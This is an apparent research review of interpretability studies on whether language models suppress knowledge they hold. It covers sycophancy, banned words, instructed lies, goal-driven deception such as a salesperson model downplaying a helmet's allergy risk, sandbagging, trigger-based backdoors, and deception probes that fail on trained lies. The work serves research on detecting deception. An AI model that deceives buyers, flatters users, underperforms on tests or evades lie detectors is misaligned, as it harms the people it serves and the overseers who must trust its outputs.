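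A reversal counts as suppression only if later layers displaced the right answer rather than revising it on evidence. A user's opinion is evidence, though often weak. Even when every user in an experiment is wrong, a single prompt doesn't reveal this to the model, so agreement on a question it was unsure about isn't clearly suppression. Agreement on a question it answers correctly nearly every time is much harder to explain as a response to evidence. Feng and colleagues' results fit this distinction, because in nearly every comparison models were more likely to adopt the suggestion when their original answer had been wrong. Shapira and colleagues treat Bayes' rule as a standard for how far an answer should move, without claiming that models follow it.

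Models that defer less to users also tend to be less open to correction. Opus 5 adopted the user's position in 21 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78 per cent. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, Opus 5 adopted it in 27 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 in 98 per cent, and Opus 5 resisted the suggestion even where the source was right. Instructions that made a model resist users also made it resist reliable sources, and the two effects had a correlation of 0.87 in these four models.

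To find out whether the same machinery is at work, Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 weights to zero in Llama-3.1-8B and in Qwen2.5-7B. They estimated how much removing each weight w would raise the loss ℓ on a sycophantic reply, meaning how much less likely the reply would become:

change in ℓ ≈ −w · ∂ℓ/∂w

The researchers removed the weights with the highest estimates, after protecting those that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions. The models became less sycophantic, including on new questions and under new kinds of pressure, and did about as well as before on general tests. But they also accepted fewer corrections from experts, textbooks and tools, none of which had been used to choose the weights. When the researchers instead chose weights to suppress updating from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 matched the original selection, compared with 70 to 85 per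 cent when they repeated that selection with new examples. Deferring to a user and learning from a source therefore depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

The pruned models could still learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt. Following mislabelled examples may therefore depend on partly different weights than deferring to a user's claim, though both can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

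## Instructions to withhold or falsify an answer

Some prompts instruct a model to withhold or falsify an answer, whereas a user's opinion only nudges it towards a different one. Such prompts may forbid a word ("Do not use the word Canberra") or ask for a falsehood ("Tell a lie about the capital of Australia"). A model that knows the capital and complies is suppressing knowledge, but it isn't deceiving the person who wrote the prompt, because that person asked for the omission or lie. A late override in such a run would be a sign that the model is following instructions.

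Prompts that tell a model to withhold or falsify an answer are a good test of whether suppression happens in the last layers. Researchers can choose questions that the model normally answers correctly, so they know it has an answer to suppress. Forbidding a word seems to produce late overrides, but telling the model to lie mostly doesn't, probably because it has started to favor a false answer by the middle layers.

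### The white bear

Psychologists have known since the 1980s that telling people not to think of a white bear can bring the bear to mind. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for something similar in models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B. They used 17 concepts, including knives and passwords, and 136 opening prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment." Each prompt came in five versions. For the white bear, one version added no instruction, one asked the model to include a white bear, one told it not to mention a white bear, one indirectly banned the bear by ruling out large white mammals of the Arctic, and one had an unrelated ban on flowers.

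Ramnauth and Scassellati trained linear probes to tell sentences that express a concept from similar sentences that don't. At the last position of the text, the probes reached an average AUC of 0.86 across layers. They then applied the probes to the prompts. Banning a concept had its largest effect at layer 3, where the concept's average score was 0.67, compared with 0.39 when the prompt didn't mention it. The effect peaked within layers 1 to 4 and shrank in deeper ones. They conclude that a banned concept stays active inside the model even when the model avoids the word.

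But the prompt itself contains the words "white bear", and the probes may simply be reading them. The scores at the positions of the concept's own words suggest as much:

| Layer | Concept absent | Ban | Request to include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Layer 0 is the word vectors before any layer has run, so it can't represent a ban, yet the score there is already 0.80 for both the ban and the request. From the middle layers on, the ban scores slightly lower than the request, the opposite of a white bear effect. Ramnauth and Scassellati acknowledge that they didn't consistently find the stronger effect, in which a ban makes the concept more prominent than a request does.

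The peak at layer 3 may also come from the wording. At that layer, the request to include the bear scored only 0.37 at the last position, about the same as no mention at all. In the paper's examples, the ban ends with "white bear", while the request ends with "in the description", several words after the bear's name. The score at such an early layer could easily reflect the words nearest the last position.

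The indirect ban was meant to address this objection by never naming the concept, but its description of an Arctic mammal still shares much of its vocabulary with sentences about white bears. In Mistral-7B, the indirect ban had its largest effect at layer 0, so the words of the description were enough to produce it. The unrelated ban doesn't help either, because the results tables give no probe scores for it and a prompt about flowers contains no bear concept for a probe to detect. A fairer comparison would keep the words and their positions nearly the same, for example "White bear: never mention it" and "White bear: always mention it".

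Ramnauth and Scassellati also report that the banned concept leaks into what the model writes. Texts written under a ban on bears resembled that concept slightly more than texts from prompts that didn't mention it (0.285 against 0.273 on a similarity scale). But texts written under a ban on flowers resembled bears even more (0.297), so the ban on bears moved the writing away from bears compared with another ban.

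Even if the probes detect more than the words of the prompt, the study doesn't show a late override. A description of the Arctic has no single right answer for later layers to overturn, and layers 1 to 4 come long before the model's prediction of the next word has settled.

### A forbidden answer that rises and falls

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that have a natural answer, such as "The capital of France is". The model had to complete them in one word, both with and without an instruction not to use the expected word. It disobeyed this instruction in 5 per cent of samples when the word's probability without it was below 0.2, and in 44 per cent when that probability was at least 0.8.

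For this last group, the table shows the average probability of the forbidden word's first token at the output. An answer counts as obedient if the model's most likely completion avoids the word.

| | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Model obeyed (465 prompts) | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Model disobeyed (438 prompts) | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The 0.22 overstates the forbidden word's remaining probability, because other words can begin with the same token. When the model obeyed, the probability of the complete word fell by 0.90 on average, so its final average can't have been much above 0.10.

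The logit lens showed the forbidden word near zero until about layer 22, where the last layer is number 27. When the model disobeyed, the word's probability then rose all the way to the output. When it obeyed, the probability rose until about layer 25 and then fell. This is the clearest sign of a late override in any of these experiments, because it concerns a single answer position within the same run. (Rana's first version had applied the final normalisation twice at the last layer. The corrected version reran every experiment and checked that the last reading matches the model's real output.)

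Patching supports the lens results. In a sample of 125 obedient runs, Rana replaced the state at the answer position with the state from the run without a ban. This raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07 when done after layer 25, by 0.24 after layer 26, and by 0.38, the full difference between the two runs, after layer 27. The last two layers therefore removed more than four fifths of the difference even when the state they received at the answer position came from a run without a ban. They could do so because they can still attend to the ban at earlier positions.

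The last layers don't seem to erase the word, however. In obedient runs on the most predictable prompts, the last MLP added 9.7 to the forbidden word's raw score, and the last attention layer subtracted only 1.2. In disobedient runs, the figures were 12.4 and 0.8. The final layer raised the forbidden word's score in both cases, so when the word lost its lead there, a rival's score must have risen more.

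This evidence doesn't establish a late override in the strict sense, for two reasons. The curves track the probability of the forbidden word, not its margin over the replacement, so they don't show how often the forbidden word was in the lead at layer 25. The replacement may also be correct, as when someone who can't say that the sky is "blue" says "azure" instead.

Banning a word sometimes made it more likely, as the white bear comparison would predict. This happened in 27 per cent of the prompts where the model disobeyed and in 13 per cent of those where it obeyed. Among the failures, it was most common with words the model was unlikely to use without the ban.

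### Suppression by mistake

An older experiment shows which parts of a model can carry out such a ban. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama 2 chat models to answer truthfully but forbade one word. For "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", they forbade either the right answer, "California", or a wrong one, such as "Florida". Forbidding the right answer lowered its odds more than 1,000-fold compared with forbidding a wrong one. Both prompts contain a ban, so the presence of a ban alone can't explain the difference.

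Wang and colleagues divided the final state of the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 parts: the initial word vector and the outputs of 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs. Copying 35 of these parts from the run that forbade the right answer into the other run was enough to suppress the answer fully. The two larger models needed 36 and 34. Most of the 35 parts were attention heads, and the ten most important heads gave about 20 per cent of their attention to the forbidden word, compared with less than 1 per cent for other heads. The strongest head was in layer 18 of 32, and others were near the end, so this suppression begins earlier than Qwen's seems to. Wang and colleagues didn't track the right answer from layer to layer, so their results don't show whether it was ever the top prediction.

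These heads sometimes suppress words that were not forbidden. When the prompt forbade the irrelevant word "floor", the model gave the correct answer, "California", a probability of 96.3 per cent. The researchers then changed the opening of the prompt to describe the model as an assistant "from California". The probability fell to 17.7 per cent, and the wrong answer "San Francisco" became the most likely. When they replaced the strongest suppressing head's output with its output from the original run, "California" came first again. The correct answer was available in the model but suppressed, so even real suppression need not reflect an instruction, let alone a motive.

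Similar suppression occurs in ordinary text generation. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) found that when a model lists several answers to a question, attention in the final layers lowers the scores of those it has already given. Without this, a model listing French cities might keep repeating Paris.

### From truth to falsehood in the middle layers

Unlike a model told to avoid a specific word, a model told to lie has to find a false answer itself. In 2024, researchers used the logit lens to compare truthful answers with lies in Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. They kept only statements that the model completed correctly when told to be truthful and incorrectly when told to lie. Truthful answers became likely in earlier layers than lies did, and they reached higher probabilities.

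At least part of this difference comes from the number of possible answers. "The capital of Australia is" has one true ending and many false ones, so "Sydney", "Melbourne" and "Perth" split the probability among them. The researchers suspected this and suggested using questions with only two answers. Their curves also tracked only the word the model finally gave, so in a lying run they would show "Sydney" rising but not whether "Canberra" had led before it.

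Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, had already used two-answer questions, asking Llama-2-70b-chat, which has 80 layers, whether simple statements were true or false. With honest prompts, the model's accuracy reached 95 per cent or more. With the best lying prompts, it was often below 5 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the model must have used the truth to get so many answers wrong.

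In one experiment, researchers trained probes to read the truth of a statement from individual attention heads under an honest prompt, then tested them under a lying prompt. In the early and middle layers, many probes still worked, some with about 90 per cent accuracy. After about layer 23, many were wrong almost every time, with accuracy as low as 10 per cent, which means the internal direction that indicated a true statement under the honest prompt now indicated a false one.

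To find out what causes the lie, Campbell and colleagues copied the outputs of attention heads from honest runs into lying runs. Copying those in layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2 to 63 per cent. They then used 50 examples from a set of science facts to select 46 heads in these layers, and copying only those heads raised accuracy on science facts to 83 per cent. On five other topics, the effect of copying the same heads depended on the wording of the lying prompt. Accuracy rose to between 40 and 72 per cent with the original prompt, and to between 89 and 99 per cent with another.

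Attention in layers before 40 contributed almost nothing directly to the scores of "True" and "False". Most of its contribution came between layers 45 and 75. So the model appears to reverse the truth around layers 19 to 23 and write out the result much later. A lens that compares the two words could easily fail to show the reversal, because there is hardly any answer to read when it happens.

A test for late-layer reversals might also examine the wrong position, because much of the computation that produces the lie happens before the model reaches the position where it answers. The patches that worked covered the last 25 positions of the prompt. When Campbell and colleagues patched the 46 heads at the last position alone, accuracy on science facts rose only from 4.4 to 8.8 per cent.

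### What a flipped direction means

Smaller models show the same turn. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, studied it mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At each layer they averaged the states for true statements and subtracted the average for false ones. This gives a direction d for each instruction, and the cosine shows how far the two directions agree:

cos(d_honest, d_lying) = (d_honest · d_lying) / (|d_honest| |d_lying|)

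A value of 1 means the directions are the same, and −1 means they are opposite. The two directions were nearly parallel in early layers, began to separate around layer 9 of 32, and were almost opposite in the later layers. The pattern held across many wordings of the instruction.

The late part of this turn is less informative than it looks. A true statement leads to "True" in an honest run and "False" in a lying run, so the two directions have to point opposite ways once a layer represents the word the model is about to write. The early part is more interesting because it suggests that the model first assesses a statement the same way whether or not it is going to lie, although assessing a statement as true doesn't yet mean preferring to answer "True".

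Yang and colleagues also found the turn in a task that involves no lying. They asked the model whether an object was to the left or right of a person who sees the scene from another side. The direction that separates left from right turned in much the same way, since the model has to convert one position into the other. A reversed direction is therefore not in itself a sign of dishonesty.

Yang and colleagues then copied average attention-head outputs from lying runs into honest runs. A few heads in the middle layers produced most of the change in the answer, and the turn grew along with it. They conclude that the lie and the turn have a common cause, not that one produces the other. They also found that when the model was told to lie but answered truthfully, its state still resembled that of successful lies along the direction that distinguishes lying prompts from honest ones. Using that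 direction to detect lies would therefore flag these true answers too.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions using sparse-autoencoder features. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the features under deceptive instructions diverged from those under truthful instructions mostly between layers 10 and 16. Truthful and neutral instructions produced almost the same features throughout. Deceptive instructions cut Llama's accuracy on simple statements from 97 to 10 per cent but had little effect on Mistral-7B, which stayed at 92 per cent.

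Linear probes could predict the answer the model was instructed to give, most accurately at about layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. Long and colleagues infer that the facts remain intact and that later layers change only the output word, but the probe results can't show this. On a true-or-false question, the lie is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that detects the truth can predict the lie just as accurately if its output is inverted. High accuracy at layer 14 is therefore equally consistent with a model that still represents the truth there and one that has already switched to the lie. Long and colleagues ran no causal test to distinguish these possibilities, and Campbell's patching results favour an early change.

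### Lies at the template tokens

Chat models put a few fixed tokens between a question and its answer, to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. These template tokens are the same for every question, but Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct uses them to prepare lies. They told the model to answer in one word and lie about the capital of Australia, then applied the logit lens at every position:

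| Position | Leading words in the late layers |
|---|---|
| Question mark | Canberra |
| A template token | New York, Sydney or Perth |
| Last position before the answer | Melbourne |

The true answer appears first and false ones follow, but the change happens between positions, not between the layers of one position. At the question mark, the prediction does switch in the last layer, from "Canberra" to the marker that ends the user's turn. This switch is unrelated to lying, because the chat format requires that marker next and the same kind of switch occurs when the model tells the truth.

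Huan and colleagues then tested which layers the lie depends on. They switched off the MLPs at the template tokens, five layers at a time, and had another model rate the answers on a scale from plain truth to convincing lie. Across 200 examples, switching off MLPs in layers 1 to 15 had the largest effect and often made the model tell the truth. It had little effect when the model was supposed to answer truthfully. One explanation is that the model already has a true answer available at the question mark but needs further computation to produce a lie.

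Blocking attention gave a more detailed timeline. Information about the subject of the question ("Australia") reaches the template tokens at around layer 10, and the order to lie reaches them at around layers 11 and 12. The result then moves to the last position at around layer 13. One of the MLP results is therefore puzzling, because the largest drop came near layer 2, before the template tokens had either piece of information. Switching off MLPs that early may damage those positions more generally. The evidence for layers 10 to 15 is stronger, since adding a direction for honesty to the states there raised the share of honest answers from 20 to 60 per cent when the model was ordered to lie.

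A few attention heads account for much of the lying. Huan and colleagues selected heads one at a time, each time adding the head whose removal, together with those already selected, reduced lying most. They used questions that the model normally got wrong less than 10 per cent of the time but answered falsely more than 90 per cent of the time when told to. Removing 12 of the model's 1,024 heads reduced lying to the ordinary error rate. When told to make something up, the intact model called Jeff Bezos a line cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads removed, it described him as the founder of Amazon despite the same instruction.

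This shows that the lie depends on those heads, but not that the heads are specific to lying. If they carry unusual instructions in general, removing them would also make the model ignore the order to lie and answer normally. Huan and colleagues did find that removing heads made the model more honest in a longer conversation, and that steering made a simulated salesperson more honest without any explicit order to lie.

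### Why a lie may show no reversal

In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction for truth starts to turn at layer 9, the instruction to lie arrives at layers 11 and 12, and the prepared lie reaches the last position at about layer 13. On plain factual questions, *The Shape of Wisdom* found that the model's answer forms at layer 15. "Sydney" can therefore lead "Canberra" from the first layer where any answer is readable, and the margin for "Canberra" may never be positive at the last position. To someone with only the lens, the lie would look like a mistake by a model that didn't know the capital.

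Only some of the experiments show something true before something else replaces it:

| Experiment | Is a true answer visible first? |
|---|---|
| Rana, forbidden words | Yes, on average, until about layer 25 of 28, though it may not lead |
| Huan and colleagues, lies | Yes, but at an earlier position in the prompt |
| Campbell and colleagues, lies | The truth of the statement is, until about layer 23 of 80, but not an answer |
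| Yang and colleagues, lies | The same, with the turn starting at about layer 9 of 32 |
| Long and colleagues, lies | No, because the probes can't separate the truth from the planned lie |
| Zephyr-7B lens readings, lies | No, because they follow only the final answer |
| Wang and colleagues, forbidden words | No, because they didn't track the answer by layer |
| Ramnauth and Scassellati, forbidden concepts | No, because the prompts have no single right answer |

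The contrast between forbidden words and lies may come from the instructions themselves, but the models also differ. A model told not to say a word can work out its usual answer and block that word at the end, while a model told to lie has to find a substitute, which takes more layers. The late override appeared in Qwen2.5-7B, where answers to factual questions take shape only at layer 20 of 28. Huan and colleagues found that lying in the same model depends on layers 13 to 23, later than in Llama, so some lies in Qwen could still involve a late reversal. Giving one model both instructions about the same capital cities would show how much of the contrast comes from the instructions rather than the model.

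## Deception in pursuit of a goal

A false answer is deception only if the model represents it as false and gives it because it serves a goal, usually by making someone believe it. A margin shows neither, because it only compares the support for two words.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, borrow a scale from research on animals to show how deception in pursuit of a goal differs from other misleading behaviour. A stick insect misleads predators by its appearance. A dog that doesn't need the toilet may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. Only the poker player is deceiving strategically. One way to tell habit from strategy is to change what the other party believes and see whether the behaviour continues. If the dog keeps whining when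 its owner plainly doesn't believe it, it is probably following a habit.

### Four answers with the same margins

Suppose four models each answer a question and, as in the Canberra example, the right answer leads by 1.5 at layer 16 and trails by 1.1 at the output. One model is playing a liar, one is agreeing with a user, one is selling a car with faulty brakes, and one is taking a test of its abilities.

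| Case | Does the model represent its answer as false? | Is it deception? |
|---|---|---|
| Role-played liar | Often, but the prompt may have changed what it believes | Not if it treats the prompt as fiction |
| Sycophantic answer | Unclear, since it may have given the user's opinion too much weight | Only if it still represents the answer as false and agrees for the sake of approval |
| Salesperson who hides the brake fault | Yes, if it uses its knowledge of the fault elsewhere | Yes, if it hides the fault to make the sale |
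| Model that underperforms on a test | Yes, if it reliably gets the same questions right elsewhere | Yes, if it wants the testers to underestimate it; no, if the prompt told it to fail |

Role-play is hard to classify as deception. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt, taken from a larger collection, in which it guards a secret facility under the White House and the President asks about a security breach. Gemini replied that the documents were safe, but it also described its posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When asked who was most likely to write prompts like those in the collection, it very often named an AI safety researcher. Gemini may therefore not have been trying to fool anyone.

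In another test, researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise. They think the prompt actually changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, Gemini was mistaken rather than lying when it said "I am Qwen".

Sycophancy usually fails the test for a different reason. Shapira and colleagues found that a user's wrong belief shifted models' answers about as much when only a private grader would see the answers as when the user would. That result is hard to explain as an attempt to please. Smith and colleagues exclude sycophancy from their definition partly because developers can measure and reduce it without determining what the model intends.

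For the salesperson and the test-taker, the best evidence comes from changing the goal. If the seller earned nothing from the sale, or the buyer had already read the inspection report, a strategic deceiver would have no reason to hide the brake fault. A model that habitually praises whatever it sells would probably still do so. Both models could have produced identical margins in the original run.

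### A helmet that causes allergic reactions

Huan and colleagues, who traced instructed lies in Llama-3.1-8B, also studied a sales conversation in which a model has a reason to lie without being told to. The model plays a salesperson, and its prompt lists a product's benefits and drawbacks. Another model plays a buyer who has heard an unconfirmed rumour about one of the drawbacks and asks about it over three rounds. The researchers varied the pressure to sell by giving the salesperson 20 different personalities, ranging from selling at all costs to valuing long-term relationships with customers.

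Two more models scored each conversation. One had the product's specifications and rated the salesperson's honesty from 1 to 10. The other had only the conversation and rated the product out of 10. This second rating was the sales score, so it measures how good the product sounded, not whether anyone bought it.

One product was a bicycle helmet that causes severe allergic reactions in over 5 per cent of users and can put them in hospital. When the buyer mentioned having sensitive skin, the salesperson replied that only "a tiny fraction" of cyclists had had problems and that it was confident the buyer would have none. When questioned further, it admitted that about 5 per cent of users had severe reactions, and then that these could be life-threatening. It scored 4 for honesty and 3 for sales.

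Huan and colleagues then steered the model with a direction they had derived from prompts asking for truths and lies. The steered salesperson disclosed the allergy risk in its first reply and scored 7 for honesty and 4 for sales. In this example the added honesty did not lower the sales score, but more honest salespeople generally made the product sound worse. Steering towards honesty usually lowered the sales score too, though less than switching to a more honest personality did. Steering towards lying raised sales scores only among the salespeople who were already the least honest. On the MMLU exam questions, steering towards honesty reduced accuracy from 61.3 per cent to between 59 and 60 per cent.

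The honesty score measures whether the salesperson contradicted the specifications, not whether it represented its statements as false. The salesperson also told the buyer, for example, that the helmet contained no latex or nickel, which the specifications didn't cover. That could be a lie to reassure the buyer or an ordinary invention. The steered salesperson also made things up, including two other helmets in the range.

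These conversations would also be difficult to study with a margin. "A tiny fraction" is misleading, but there is no single obvious correct word to compare it with. A salesperson who leaves out the allergy risk gives no false answer, so there is nothing to compare.

### Committing to deception before the answer

In *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026), four reasoning models also had reasons to deceive but were not told to. They played a card game that rewards bluffing, guided someone through a maze, gave investment advice, sold used cars and negotiated over job offers.

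In the sales task, the seller had a private list of the car's defects, and the researchers counted a reply as deceptive if it hid or played down one of them. The other tasks had similar fixed rules, so nobody had to judge whether an answer seemed dishonest.

To find where a model commits to deception, Merrill and Srivastava let it continue 50 times from different points in its reasoning and counted how often it ended in deception. Duszenko and colleagues used much the same method for sycophancy.

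The researchers call a sentence a commitment juncture if it raised the share of deceptive endings by more than 30 percentage points. On average, the first one came between 57 and 67 per cent of the way through the reasoning. But only 16 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's deceptive runs contained one, and the highest share in any model was 58 per cent. Many deceptive runs therefore had no single sentence that sharply raised the chance of deception, even though the researchers had selected situations in which the same model sometimes deceived and sometimes didn't.

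They also looked for internal signs of commitment by training classifiers on four tasks and testing them on the fifth. Classifiers given only the words did little better than chance, with an AUC of at most 0.54. Classifiers did modestly better with the model's final-layer state (0.65 to 0.71) or its attention patterns (0.64 to 0.73). In one model, steering a small set of attention heads just before the commitment also had a modest effect, lowering the rate of deception from 63 to 52 per cent.

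The fixed rules label deception by what a model did, regardless of what it intended. In the maze, any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the model misread the map. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge this problem.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model could make a dangerous ability look harmless by underperforming on purpose, which is often called sandbagging. To show that the model is being deceptive, researchers need evidence that it can do the task and that it fails in order to influence the result.

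A wrong answer can be deliberate without being deceptive. Smith and colleagues describe a question about viruses in which the user says that the correct letter will help build a biological weapon, and asks for only a letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then said it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Because it disclosed this immediately, the wrong letter is very unlikely to have been meant to deceive. It seems to have been a way to refuse while still following the instruction to give a letter.

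Much of the work on where underperformance arises inside a model is informal. Independent researchers have posted preliminary experiments on an online forum, using small models prompted to do badly. Because the models were instructed to give wrong answers, the results are weak evidence about a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goal. One post locates the effect at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where removing a single direction restored some of the lost accuracy. Layer 12 is about halfway through the model's 26 layers, so it is not a late layer.

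Another post, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, found a direction that distinguishes test-like prompts from ordinary ones. Changing that direction had no clear effect on how much the model underperformed. The post also compared two ways of deciding which wrong answers were deliberate. They agreed on only about half of the questions, which makes the labels too uncertain for a detector to do well on them.

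### Probes and their labels

Most attempts to detect deception from a model's internal states use linear probes, which need examples labelled as honest or deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that these labels are the main obstacle. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be responding by reflex. A model in an invented scenario may be role-playing, and a prompt may have changed the model's beliefs. A probe that performs well on these examples might still miss strategic deception.

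An error in setting a probe's threshold can inflate its reported accuracy. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies with a threshold meant to flag 1 per cent of ordinary ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found an error in how the released code set that threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 per cent.

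Cooney and colleagues also examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They therefore trained 13 models of their own and checked whether these models held the intended beliefs. Some, for example, had learned to treat the user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, one of these models used the feminine form "allée", so it was using the belief it denied. Another kind of model did badly on maths questions in English but normally in other languages. On 94 per cent of new maths questions, it mentioned underperforming in its reasoning.

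The table shows how well four detectors worked when ordinary models were prompted to lie and when these specially trained models lied. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe based on the 2025 design | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe read after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
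| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Judge that reads the model's written reasoning | not compared here | 0.82 |

The first probe still had an AUC of 0.75 on trained lies, so it tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but the threshold no longer separated them. The judge had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the model's reasoning. Tests of lie detection generally have this problem, because researchers can include only lies they have some way to detect, which leaves out the best-hidden ones.

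Probes can also pick up the wording of a lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied replies in which Llama-3.3-70B denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests had shown that it knew. Such denials made up 125 of the 139 lies. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge, without looking inside the model, therefore gave an AUC of 0.916.

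To remove this clue, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all read "I do not know the answer." Directions derived from deceptive role-play now did no better than random ones. A direction that separates questions the model can answer from questions nobody can answer worked on two of four models and narrowly on a third. This result is relevant to the part of the definition about what the model represents as false, but it doesn't show why the model denied knowing, which may have been to prevent harm. Across the wider set of lies, none of the six detectors they compared caught half the lies in any model when they allowed false alarms on 1 per cent of honest answers.

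Labels on a model's internal features can be unreliable too. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B in a game where players gain by lying about which faction they belong to. Turning down features that an automatic system had labelled as related to deception didn't stop the model from lying.

### Has anyone measured a reversal?

Almost none of this work could have detected a late-layer reversal. Huan and colleagues used the logit lens on instructed lies but not in the salesperson scenario. Merrill and Srivastava measured changes between sentences, and their state-based classifiers used only the final layer. Cooney and colleagues applied each probe to a single layer.

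Readings at several layers aren't enough to show a reversal either. *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025) trained a deception classifier at each of the 64 layers of QwQ-32B and found steady performance in layers 39 to 50. This shows where deceptive and honest runs are easy to tell apart, but not which answer the model favored at each layer. On the denials of hazardous knowledge, Al Zami and colleagues found that a standard probe at layer 20 of Llama's 80 layers usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies (AUC 0.12), while one trained the same way at the middle layer did well at scoring lies higher. The two probes read different directions, and neither compares a true answer with a false one, so their disagreement doesn't establish a reversal.

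*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), the closest test, trained GPT-2 to answer simple questions wrongly when the prompt contained a trigger word and correctly otherwise. The logit lens recovered the right answer from the intermediate layers in only 5 to 15 per cent of cases. Nyoma thinks the lens reads GPT-2's middle layers poorly, so the right answer may have been there in a form it couldn't decode. Either way, the result doesn't support the idea that the model computes the truth and then suppresses it.

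Nyoma did find that the leading word changed more often across the upper layers in triggered runs. The number of different leading words distinguished these runs from honest ones with an AUC of 0.92, and from those of a model trained only on wrong answers with an AUC of 0.97. However, only the triggered prompts contained the trigger word, which could itself have made the readings less stable. A learned response to a trigger is also closer to the dog's whining than to a deliberate bluff in poker.

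None of these studies shows that a late-layer reversal in one of the most capable models is a sign of deception it wasn't instructed to carry out. Hardly anyone has looked for such reversals, so the lack of findings isn't evidence that they don't happen. Outside researchers usually can't read the internal states of the leading commercial models, and the clearest cases of deception involve long conversations rather than one-word answers. Because nobody knows how often deception produces a reversal, a reversal alone doesn't justify accusing a model of deception.

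Many deceptive answers may show no reversal. Instructed lies often form by the middle layers, and a reasoning model can commit to a lie many sentences before it answers. If a model selling a car has already written in its reasoning that it will deny the brake fault, "no" may be its top prediction at every layer when the buyer asks whether the brakes have a problem.

Researchers could test for deception directly by having a large open model sell a car with a known brake fault. A buyer would ask whether the brakes work, and researchers would compare the margin of the true answer with and without a commission for the seller. If late overrides appeared only with the commission, and mostly when the buyer didn't already know about the fault, they would be much better evidence of deception than any reversal reported so far.

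## Reversals as a detector and as a way to recover answers

Even if suppression nearly always caused a late reversal, a detector that treated every late reversal as suppressed knowledge would usually be wrong, because suppressed answers are probably rare and harmless reversals are common. Recovering answers by undoing reversals has the same problem, because it also undoes the reversals that corrected a wrong earlier prediction.

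### Sixteen out of 212

Suppose, with invented rates, that a model suppresses what it knows in 2 per cent of its answers. Reversals occur in 80 per cent of those answers and in 20 per cent of the rest. Of 1,000 answers, 20 then involve suppression, and 16 of these reverse. Of the other 980, 196 reverse. A reversal therefore means suppression in 16 of 212 cases:

P(suppressed | reversal) = (0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.20) ≈ 0.075

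A reversal is informative because it raises the chance of suppression from 2 to 7.5 per cent. For that chance to reach 50 per cent, reversals would have to be 49 times as common among suppressed answers as among the others, but here they are only 4 times as common. In an experiment that produces suppression in half of its runs, about 80 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct, so its success there would be a poor guide to how well it works in ordinary use.

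A neutral control prompt helps a lot. It asks the same question without the suspected cause, such as the user's opinion. If the model really suppressed an answer, it should give a different one to the neutral version. Some other answers will change too, because the model was unsure or because the wording matters. *Fragile Reasoning*, for instance, examines answers that flip when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning (*Fragile Reasoning* (2026)). Suppose that 5 per cent of the 980 unsuppressed answers change for such reasons, and that a fifth of these also reverse:

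| What raises the alarm | Suppressed answers | Other answers | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reversal | 16 | 196 | 7.5% |
| A different answer to the neutral prompt | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| Both | 16 | 10 | 62% |

The control alone does better than the reversal alone and doesn't require access to the model's internal state. How much the reversal adds depends on an assumption that could easily be wrong. If 80 per cent of the harmlessly changed answers also reverse, the last row has 39 false alarms instead of 10, and the share falls back to 29 per cent.

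The control is also useful outside experiments, where the right answer may be unknown. The margin can then be computed using the model's neutral answer instead.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave models eight examples all labelled "cat", then a description of a dog. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens put "dog" ahead of "cat" on nearly every item at layers 9 to 11 and on none by layer 14. When the examples had balanced labels, "dog" also led on nearly every item in the middle layers but on only 49 per cent at the end, so at least half of the items reversed without any misleading pattern in the examples. Reversals in this model were therefore at most about twice as common with the misleading labels as without them, which makes them a weaker signal here than in the invented calculation.

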